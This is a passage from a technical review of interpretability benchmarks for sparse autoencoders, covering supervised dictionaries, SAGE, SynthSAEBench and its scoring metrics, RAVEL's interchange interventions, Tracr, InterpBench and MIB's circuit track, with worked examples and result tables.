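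**Control.** The researchers tried to change one attribute by adding or removing a few latents. An edit succeeded if the model made the same prediction as when they inserted activations from a sentence that really had the new value. Swapping one direction for another in the supervised dictionary achieved this more than 80% of the time. With up to six changes, the task-trained SAEs could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The results for the subject were mostly unclear, because leaving the activations alone often gave the same prediction. SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more changes for any reliable effect, and some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. These SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs with directions fixed at random.

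**Interpretability.** For each latent, the researchers searched for a simple description in terms of the attributes, such as "the subject is John" or "the indirect object is one of these ten names", and scored the description by F1. Many latents in both kinds of SAE had good descriptions. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance. The supervised dictionary passes this test automatically because the attributes define its directions.

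So the SAEs trained on web text had many latents that were easy to describe but gave poor control over the task. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, and better ones might narrow the gap.

The researchers also used the supervised dictionary to identify two errors in the SAEs. In one attention head, both names affected the output, but the indirect object's directions were slightly longer. SAEs often found a latent for every indirect object, but never for more than 22 of the 216 possible subjects, even with far more latents and training data. When the researchers shrank the indirect object's directions, the SAEs found more subjects, which suggests that the stronger feature had kept them from finding the weaker one. The second error was to split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. In an artificial example, the researchers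 showed that such splitting can give a lower training loss than the two correct latents, so more data would not necessarily fix it.

### SAGE

Building this standard required the earlier study of the circuit and a separate SAE for each part of it. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automates the circuit analysis. It changes one attribute of a sentence, estimates which connections between attention heads affect the answer most, and builds a supervised dictionary at those connections. It then estimates how an SAE trained on a whole layer's activations would reconstruct a single head's output, so a few SAEs are enough.

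Venhoff and colleagues applied SAGE to GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B, and added a task in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Edits using the supervised dictionaries again succeeded over 80% of the time, more often than those using SAEs. For one group of connections in Gemma-2-2B, two changes produced the right edit 25% of the time with an SAE of about 65,000 latents, and about 5% of the time with one of 16,000. With 16 changes, the success rate was 40% to 50%. SAGE automates the search for where an attribute is represented, but a researcher still has to choose the attributes.

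### Whether the labels match the model's own features

All of these tests assume that the model represents its task in roughly the terms the researcher chose. If the model uses different terms, an SAE could describe it correctly and still score low.

The first Othello probes used the obvious labels for discs, black and white, and had to be non-linear to work well. Linear probes succeeded once researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The chess model uses the same scheme. With labels for black and white, an SAE could have scored badly on the board metrics for finding the right features. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by building on the earlier probing work, but in a less familiar model, researchers may not have found the right labels yet.

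They admit that their metrics are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. Board reconstruction reduces this problem because it can use latents for combinations of pieces as well as for single squares. On 6 of the 15 kinds of chess property, including forks and pins, even a linear probe scored below 0.95. The model may not represent these properties linearly, so a low SAE score on them is weak evidence about the SAE's quality.

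The evidence for the Othello labels is more direct. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a probe that identified the contents of each square with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations, a newly trained probe was right only 33% of the time, no better than chance. This makes a second linear copy of the board unlikely but doesn't rule out a non-linear one, so it only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that the model has a single representation of the board.

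Even if the labels are right, a good SAE might not have one latent per square. Late in an Othello game, 50 squares may be occupied, and a dictionary with one latent per square would need 50 active latents to describe them. Latents for common groups of discs could describe the same board with fewer active latents, which would lower the sparsity penalty. The same penalty leads to feature absorption. Low coverage may therefore result more from the sparsity penalty than from a difference between the researcher's concepts and the model's.

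Makelov and colleagues discuss the objection by imagining a model that represents each name as a direction for the name's usual gender plus a small correction. Changing a name would then take two edits instead of one, which is still easy, but the directions might look quite unlike those in the supervised dictionary. They also imagine latents that each stand for a small group of names, where the groups overlap and a combination of latents identifies one name. They think their own SAEs most resembled this second arrangement.

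Their first answer is to test the labels before using them. They rejected the seemingly natural description of a sentence by its first, second and third names because it approximated the activations poorly. This test can't select a single correct description, however, because a dictionary that combined each name with its position produced almost the same reconstructions as the one they used.

Their second answer is that the control test does not depend on labels for the latents. An algorithm chooses which latents to change separately for each sentence, whether or not those latents have a clear meaning, so an SAE with overlapping groups of names could pass. Their third answer is that people will want to control things like names anyway, so it is useful to know whether an SAE allows it.

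The second and third answers are convincing if the goal is to control the model. An SAE that needs 32 changes to replace one name is a poor tool for replacing names, whatever features the model uses. But this doesn't show that the SAE describes the model inaccurately. The algorithm also chooses latents by how close they bring the activation to the desired one, and a different search might find a better edit.

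### From narrow tasks to language models in general

Unlike a chess position, ordinary text has no complete description. Board features are also unusually dense, since dozens of pieces are present at once, while SAEs rely on few features being active at a time. This may make board games harder for an SAE than language, though they may be easier in other ways. A training method that beats another on chess is worth trying on a language model, but the ranking might not carry over.

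Board games also can't settle how well the model understands its task. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on a model trained on championship Othello games. The model could predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another, even though both openings led to the same board. Cao and colleagues conclude that the board can be read almost perfectly from a model that still relies on memorised patterns. Vafa and colleagues did not find this problem in a model trained on random games. The Othello model used in the SAE tests was also trained on random games, but the chess model was trained on games between people.

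The indirect-object task is closer to normal use because GPT-2 Small learned from ordinary text. But the sentences follow only three templates, and the SAEs trained on web text had to represent much other material as well. These SAEs' poor control over names is good evidence of how they perform on this task, but it doesn't establish how well they represent the rest of what the model learned, for which nobody has built a supervised dictionary.

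## Synthetic activations whose features are known exactly

Nobody can list all the features a language model uses, so researchers sometimes generate artificial activations from features they choose themselves. They then train an SAE on these activations and compare its latents with the chosen features. Chanin and colleagues did this with four features when they studied absorption. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used more features than its vectors had dimensions, and grouped the features so that those in the same group tended to fire together. Most of these tests were small and used their own settings, which makes their results hard to compare.

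*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger, standard version with 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Anyone can download the same features. Training an SAE on them takes 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so researchers have time to repeat an experiment with several seeds.

### How the program generates an activation

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ of length one. An activation is

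$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,d_i + b$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is usually zero, and $b$ is a constant vector. The assumption that features are directions that add up, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is true here by construction.

The strengths make the task difficult. For each activation, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature. The feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which makes the most common features fire on up to 40% of activations and the rarest on 0.05%. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
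2. It draws a strength for each firing feature, averaging about 5 for common features and 4 for rare ones.
3. It silences every feature whose parent is silent. This affects 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees like "animal", "dog", "golden retriever". Each feature above the bottom level of a tree has four children.
4. If several children of one parent are firing, it keeps one at random and silences the others, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
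5. It makes a child stronger or weaker according to how strongly its parent fires.
6. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up.

Silencing features would make child features fire less often than intended, so the program raises their chance of firing in the first step. On average, 34 features fire in each activation.

With so many features in 768 dimensions, their directions have to overlap. Cosine similarity measures this overlap, and is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15.

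Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features in the synthetic data. They assume that a real language model has more features than any SAE has latents, so a realistic test should also give the SAE fewer latents than features. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, but the assumption is common.

Having too few latents also distorts the ones an SAE has. Suppose "mammal" and "pig" are perpendicular features of strength 1, half of all mammals are pigs, and the SAE has a mammal latent but no pig latent. If the latent reproduces the mammal feature exactly, the squared error is 1 on pigs and 0 on other mammals, or 0.5 on average. If it adds half of the pig feature every time it fires, the error is 0.25 on all mammals. Training therefore favours mixing the features, which researchers call hedging, even though the resulting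 latent's cosine similarity with the mammal feature is only 0.89.

### Comparing latents with the true features

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the latents' directions match the features' directions. A program calculates the cosine between every latent and every feature, ignoring its sign. It then pairs each latent with a different feature so that the average cosine of the pairs is as high as possible. That average is the MCC. Take two latents and two features with these cosines:

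| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Latent 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Pairing latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B gives an average of 0.85, and the opposite pairing gives 0.35, so the MCC is 0.85. Because each latent must be paired with a different feature, the MCC penalises duplicate latents. If latent 2 had cosines of 0.8 with A and 0.3 with B, both latents would be closest to A, but one would have to be paired with B, and the MCC would fall to 0.6.

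The F1 score measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to it in direction. Suppose a feature is present in 80 activations and its latent fires on 50, of which 40 contain the feature. The precision is 40/50, or 0.8, and the recall is 40/80, or 0.5, which gives an F1 of about 0.62. The benchmark reports the average F1 over all latents. Several latents can be matched with the same feature, so the benchmark also reports uniqueness, the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents.

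Feature absorption lowers both scores. In the earlier example, one latent points halfway between "pig" and "mammal", so its cosine with "pig" is 0.71. The mammal latent has the right direction but doesn't fire on pigs. If half of all mammals are pigs, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

### The Matryoshka loss

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by changing the training loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. Apart from an extra term that revives latents that have stopped firing, the loss is

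$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{128,\,512,\,2048,\,4096\}} \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. The first 128 latents contribute to all four reconstructions, while the last 2,048 contribute only to the largest.

Suppose a small dictionary contains only the mammal latent, a larger one also contains the pig latent, and an activation contains both features at strength 1. If each latent represents its own feature and both fire, the small dictionary misses "pig", for an error of 1, and the large dictionary has no error. If the pig latent absorbs "mammal" and the mammal latent stays silent, the large dictionary still has no error, but the small one reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the error of the full dictionary, which is zero in both cases. The Matryoshka loss also includes the small dictionary's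 error, so it penalizes absorption.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compared an ordinary SAE with a Matryoshka SAE on a small tree of features in 20 dimensions. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing when a child was present, and its latents' directions closely matched the true ones. Matryoshka SAEs usually reconstruct activations slightly worse, because training must also make the early latents reconstruct them without the later ones, instead of only minimising the full dictionary's error.

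### The Matching Pursuit encoder

Most SAEs calculate all their latents at once from the same activation. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, adapted from an older signal-processing algorithm, selects them one at a time. It has no separate encoder weights and uses the decoder's directions for both jobs:

1. Set the residual, the part of the activation still to be explained, equal to the whole activation.
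2. Project the residual onto every latent's direction and select the latent with the largest projection.
3. Use that projection as the latent's firing strength, and subtract the latent's direction, multiplied by this strength, from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $k$ selections have been made. If a latent comes up more than once, add its strengths together.

Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains them at strengths 2 and 1, so the activation is (2.6, 0.8). Its projections onto the two directions are 2.6 and 2.2, so the encoder selects the first latent at strength 2.6. Subtracting that latent's contribution leaves a residual of (0, 0.8), whose projection onto the second direction is 0.64. The encoder finds the right latents but sets their strengths at 2.6 and 0.64 instead of 2 and 1. Using the original projections as the strengths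 would have counted the overlap between the directions twice.

Costa and colleagues designed the method to handle hierarchies of concepts. After the encoder subtracts a general concept such as "mammal" from an activation representing a pig, the residual contains what is particular to the pig, which later steps can detect.

### Recovery and reconstruction favour different designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each setting. The table gives the average scores at an L0 of 25, taken from the documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are present at a time, so this L0 would suit an SAE that had learned exactly those 4,096.

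| Design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The Matryoshka SAE recovers the features best but reconstructs worse than every design except the standard one. Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction and the worst F1, and about one in six of its latents adds no new feature to those already matched. A researcher who compared these SAEs only by reconstruction at the same L0 would choose the one whose latents are the worst detectors. The standard deviation of F1 between seeds was less than 0.005, so chance can't explain the large gaps.

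The ranking still depends somewhat on L0. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK's F1 rises to 0.82 and the Matryoshka SAE's falls to 0.86. BatchTopK also has a slightly higher MCC at this L0 (0.753 against 0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the Matryoshka SAE's decline at low L0 to latents that almost never fire, which they consider a training problem rather than a design flaw.

Raising L0 makes more latents fire on each activation, so the SAE misses fewer features (higher recall) but detects more that aren't there (lower precision). No design reaches a near-perfect F1 at any L0. Some designs do better at an L0 below 25, which Decode Research attributes to absorption. An SAE with absorption needs fewer latents per activation, so a higher L0 makes it fire unnecessary ones.

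Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, while keeping 16,384 features, to find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructed activations well but recovered features poorly. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. More overlap reduced explained variance for the other designs but increased it for Matching Pursuit, even as Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that the method uses the overlap to improve its reconstruction without learning the features.

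This is plausible given how the encoder works. At each step, it selects the latent that best fits the residual. The residual contains traces of features that have no latent in the SAE, and some of the 4,096 latent directions will line up with these traces by chance. Firing one of those latents reduces the error even when the feature it is supposed to represent is absent.

Supervised probes did much better than any of these SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true firings as labels, and the average F1 was 0.974. The best SAE averaged 0.88, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the SAE's average covers whichever features its latents matched. Still, the gap is large, and it agrees with findings on language models, where probes trained directly on activations also tend to beat SAEs.

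### Whether failure here predicts failure on a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are linear, and the two researchers think a design that can't recover features even when this is true is unlikely to work on a real language model.

Results on Gemma-2-2B support this for Matching Pursuit. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compared Matching Pursuit, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents and trained on 300 million tokens. Matching Pursuit again gave the best reconstruction. But it had more feature absorption than the other two designs, and classifiers using 1 or 16 of its latents were less accurate. Matryoshka SAEs had the worst reconstruction and the least absorption. Chanin cautions that this was not a rigorous analysis.

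The agreement is encouraging but is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Chanin published the Gemma results before the benchmark, and the strengths of Matryoshka SAEs were also already known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five such findings that their synthetic data reproduces. Many possible settings for that data might reproduce the same five findings but give different results for a new design.

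Matching Pursuit did better than the other methods in another synthetic test. Costa and colleagues used 20 concepts, comprising 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Concepts on different levels were perpendicular, while those on the same level could overlap. When the overlap was low, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but distorted the similarities between siblings. Only Matching Pursuit recovered both kinds of relationship, though it too failed once the overlap was high enough.

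Differences in how the directions overlap may explain the disagreement. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), matching pursuit can identify the right components among strongly overlapping directions as long as the overlap stays within small groups. The overlap stays within such groups in Costa and colleagues' tree, but the directions in SynthSAEBench are random, so each one overlaps slightly with thousands of others, and a child's direction has no special relationship with its parent's. A design that fails under one arrangement may therefore succeed under another, and the lower-bound argument holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than a real model in any way that affects how well the design works.

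The benchmark's features may overlap more than those of a large model, which would make it harder in that respect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that it has about as much overlap as a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They also calculate that larger models, which have more dimensions, would have much less overlap even with trillions of features. Matching Pursuit recovered features better as overlap fell, so its very low F1 here may exaggerate how badly it would do on large models. The Gemma comparison is better evidence against the method than the synthetic score alone.

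A good score on the benchmark doesn't guarantee that an SAE will work well on language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't claim that it does. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude in a loop to propose changes to the SAE, test them and write up the results. The changes raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the probes, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was an encoder that makes a first estimate of the latents, reconstructs the activation and uses the remaining error to correct the estimate once. This encoder seemed to break on language models with the setting that worked best on synthetic data. When the correction was weaker, Chanin could not distinguish any benefit from noise. He suspects that some of the improvement came from overfitting the changes to one synthetic dataset.

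### Whether SAE training or non-linear features are to blame

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs fall short not only on language models, whose features may not be linear, but also on SynthSAEBench, where all the features are. They conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs' designs and training, not the assumption of linear features.

The probes' high scores on the synthetic data are good evidence that suitable encoder weights exist and that training without labels doesn't find them. This is because a supervised probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and applies a threshold, and a JumpReLU latent decides whether to fire in the same way. The later improvement to 0.97 also supports this conclusion, because it came from changing the SAE while the data stayed the same. A commenter on Chanin's post reported an F1 of 0.989 after switching off latents whose removal did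 not hurt the reconstruction. If this result holds up, it is possible to score higher than the probes.

The MCC falls short of 1 partly because a narrow dictionary gets a lower squared error by hedging. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true feature strengths, in effect giving it a perfect encoder, and the MCC still reached only about 0.87. A dictionary of 4,096 latents can in principle score 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which uses SynthSAEBench to check other metrics, includes such a dictionary, copied directly from the true directions, but training to minimise squared error leads away from it. Perfect directions would therefore probably require a different loss or a wider SAE, as well as a better encoder.

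Non-linear features could still harm SAEs on real models. SynthSAEBench shows that current SAEs don't work well even when the features are linear. It has no non-linear features, so it can't measure how much harm they do. SAEs trained on a language model could face both problems, and fixing the training might then remove only part of the gap between SAEs and probes.

Some evidence suggests that non-linear features exist. Costa and colleagues cite studies in which representations of the days of the week needed more than one dimension, and representations in a small sequence-copying network couldn't be read linearly. If the seven days lay around a circle, no single direction would represent the day of the week. An SAE might use several latents to cover the circle, and there would be no true direction to compare them with when computing the MCC.

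*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) built a synthetic test for non-linear features, using 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, instead of single directions. TopK SAEs captured the spaces containing these shapes best at an intermediate level of sparsity. Even when an SAE captured a shape poorly, the researchers could recover its structure afterwards. SAEs can therefore still be useful when features are non-linear, but their success has to be judged differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would like to add such features to SynthSAEBench, though they expect scoring to be difficult.

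### Settings that nobody can check

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso based some of their settings on real data. The average length of the activations matches one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and the range from common to rare features imitates the frequencies of words. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate, how deep their hierarchies go or how much they overlap. Real models may also have properties that nobody has thought to include. The correlations in the published settings are mild, since the random numbers that decide whether two features fire typically have a correlation of only about 0.05, positive or negative.

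One response is to change the settings and check whether the conclusions still hold. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees, Matryoshka SAEs generally remained best at recovery and Matching Pursuit remained best at reconstruction. But when they made firing strengths much more variable, the standard ReLU SAE had the best MCC of all five designs, and they don't know why. The settings can also drastically change how many features are recovered. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that with 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, most designs recovered almost none of them.

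Chanin plans to build a collection of synthetic models with different properties, and a commenter suggested having a second AI agent search for settings under which a new design fails. A design that did well across such a collection would depend less on one guess about what language models are like. Researchers would still have to test it on a language model, where the features are unknown and comparisons cost far more. Chanin estimates that properly evaluating a single design change on a language model can cost over $1,000 in computing.

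## Known causal variables and circuits: RAVEL, InterpBench and MIB

A language model uses its features to choose the next word, so a researcher can test a proposed feature by changing it and checking whether the output changes as predicted. This test isn't possible with a synthetic dataset, where nothing depends on the features once the program has generated them.

### Changing one fact about a city

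Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this idea into a benchmark. Their basic tool is the interchange intervention, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Suppose a researcher thinks that one direction in the activations represents a city's continent. The test takes three steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record how far Tokyo's activation extends along that direction.
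2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and give Paris's activation the recorded value along that direction, leaving the rest of it alone.
3. Let the model finish, and check whether it answers "Asia" instead of "Europe".

The researcher then repeats the swap with the prompt "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", the direction controls the continent but not the language.

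For example, let Paris's activation be (3, 1), Tokyo's (1, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Paris's component along the direction is 2.6 and Tokyo's is 3.8, a difference of 1.2. Adding 1.2 times the direction to Paris's activation gives (3.72, 1.96), which has Tokyo's component along the direction and keeps Paris's component at right angles to it.

Setting a component to zero can put the model in a state that no input would produce. A swap instead uses a value that the component takes for another input.

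The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes each. Huang and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, and kept only entities and prompts for which it nearly always gave the right answer. For an attribute $A$, such as the continent, $\text{Cause}(A)$ is the share of swaps after which the model gives the second city's value of $A$. $\text{Iso}_B(A)$ is the share after which it still gives the first city's value of another attribute $B$. With $n$ other attributes, the isolation and Disentangle scores are

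$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{B \neq A}\text{Iso}_B(A), \qquad \text{Disentangle}(A) = \frac{\text{Cause}(A)+\text{Iso}(A)}{2}$$

Leaving the activation unchanged gives an isolation score near 100% and a Cause score near 0%, so the Disentangle score is about 50%.

### Distributed alignment search against SAEs

The most successful methods on RAVEL were versions of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its directions from the results of swaps. It starts with a few random directions at right angles to one another. For each pair of training prompts, it swaps the two activations along these directions and compares the model's answer with the desired one. It then adjusts the directions, but not the model, to make the desired answer more likely. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the directions, the edited activation is

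$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}})$$

Ordinary DAS optimizes only the Cause score. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also optimizes for leaving the other attributes unchanged.

For comparison, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on sentences from Wikipedia, and used a linear classifier to choose the latents that best predicted each attribute. They also tried swapping individual neurons chosen by a learned mask, and directions from a supervised probe. The table gives the scores in percent. The last two columns are for cities not in the training data.

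| Method | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompts | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Probe directions | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Masked neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

On average, the SAEs did no better than an edit that changes nothing. Swapping the latents chosen for a city's language changed the answer only 5% of the time. Swapping those chosen for its country changed the answer 70% of the time but left the other attributes intact only 40% of the time.

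The comparison disadvantaged the SAEs in two ways. First, the classifier selected latents that predicted an attribute, which don't necessarily change the model's answer. Second, an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so passing an activation through it can alter the answer even before the swap. DAS avoids this problem because it leaves everything outside its directions unchanged. The result is evidence against this way of using SAEs more than against SAEs in general. SAEBench later included a version of RAVEL.

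Some pairs of attributes were hard for every method to separate. Changing Paris's continent to Asia while keeping its language as French is feasible, because the model represents continent and language fairly separately. Changing its country to Japan while keeping the language as French is much harder, since all five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language. The isolation score also requires the continent to remain Europe when the country changes to Japan, so a method loses points if the continent changes too, even though that is a reasonable inference. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible, and treat inseparable attributes as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

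### Compiling a program into a network

RAVEL fixes the right answers in advance, but nobody knows where Llama 2 stores a city's continent. Researchers can instead build a network whose mechanism is known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models.

The programs are written in RASP, a small language with two main kinds of instruction. One kind works on each position in the text separately, for example by checking whether the token there is "x". The other selects certain positions and averages their values. The first kind corresponds to a transformer's MLP layers, which process positions separately, and the second to its attention heads, which move information between positions.

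One of the example programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", its first instruction marks each "x" and gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second averages these marks over the positions so far and gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program as follows:

1. It draws a graph showing which instructions depend on which others.
2. It works out what values each instruction can produce.
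3. It translates each instruction into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It gives every intermediate result its own dimensions in the activations.
6. It writes out the weights.

In the compiled network, one dimension holds the marks and another holds the fraction, so a researcher knows exactly what an interpretability method should find. But most of the weights are zero and no two results share a dimension, so a method could do well on this network and fail on an ordinarily trained one.

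### InterpBench

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more natural networks to follow Tracr's programs. They started from an existing technique called interchange intervention training, in which a researcher assigns each step of the program to a component of a new network, such as an attention head. During training, the loss penalises any difference between the program's output after a swap on one step and the network's output after a swap on the matching component.

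This is not enough to determine the circuit, because training never swaps the unassigned components. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes $3x+2$ and a three-node network in which only one node is supposed to perform the computation. The network can give the right answers and pass every swap on that node while the other two still affect the output. For instance, one could add $x$ and the other subtract it. Their contributions would cancel out, but swapping just one would change the answer.

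Their stricter version also swaps the unassigned components and penalises the network if its answer changes. Training continued until the networks passed both kinds of swap test on all the validation data. The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them with circuits from Tracr programs. The other has a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. The networks' weights are much more like those from ordinary training than Tracr's are.

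However, the circuits are known only with respect to swaps. Gupta and colleagues found that setting some unassigned components to zero changed the output. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

They used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. Each method scores the connections between components by importance. The methods were compared on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect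 of all the interventions at once from the network's gradients. EAP with integrated gradients, a refinement that combines several such estimates, did about as well as ACDC.

These rankings may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. Training them to pass every swap left them with very small gradients, which could have disadvantaged plain EAP and subnetwork probing. Each network also performs only one simple task. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

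### MIB's circuit track

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on larger models. It uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, as well as a small network trained to contain a known circuit, as in InterpBench. The four tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding individual variables.

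In the circuit track, a program keeps the connections a method has selected and replaces the rest with their values from a different input, which has a different right answer. Let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers the original right answer to the other one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection replaced. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, −3 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit can also exceed 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer. With $m = 7$, it would score 1.25.

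Mueller and colleagues use two measures because researchers want circuits for different purposes. Both cover circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better, even when faithfulness exceeds 1. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so any departure from the full model increases it, and lower is better. CMD is more relevant for a researcher who wants to know how the model works, including the parts that cause mistakes.

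Large circuits account for most of both areas. A method that reproduced none of the model's behaviour with 1% of the connections, and all of it with 2%, would still have a CMD below 0.02. A low CMD therefore doesn't guarantee that a method's smallest circuits reproduce the model's behaviour well.

The table shows some results for indirect object identification. The known-circuit column gives AUROC on the small network, where higher is better, and the other two columns give CMD.

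| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact swaps, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Integrated gradients on inputs did best on average over all tasks and both measures. Exact swaps, which the gradient methods approximate, did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because exact swaps are slow, which limited them to too few examples. Testing connections one at a time can also be a poor guide to what happens when many change together.

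Exact swaps had the best (lowest) CMD on GPT-2 Small but the worst (lowest) AUROC on the known circuit. So a method can find circuits that reproduce one model's behaviour very well and still fail to identify the true connections in another, though one small network isn't enough to show that faithfulness is a bad guide in general.

A shared task at the BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop invited new entries, and three teams submitted eight methods to its circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and raised the CPR for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients on inputs. Another team estimated each connection's effect on repeated samples of the data and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign. This gave some of the lowest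 CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. The published results include no known-circuit scores for the new methods, so it is unclear whether they identify true connections more accurately.

### MIB's variable track

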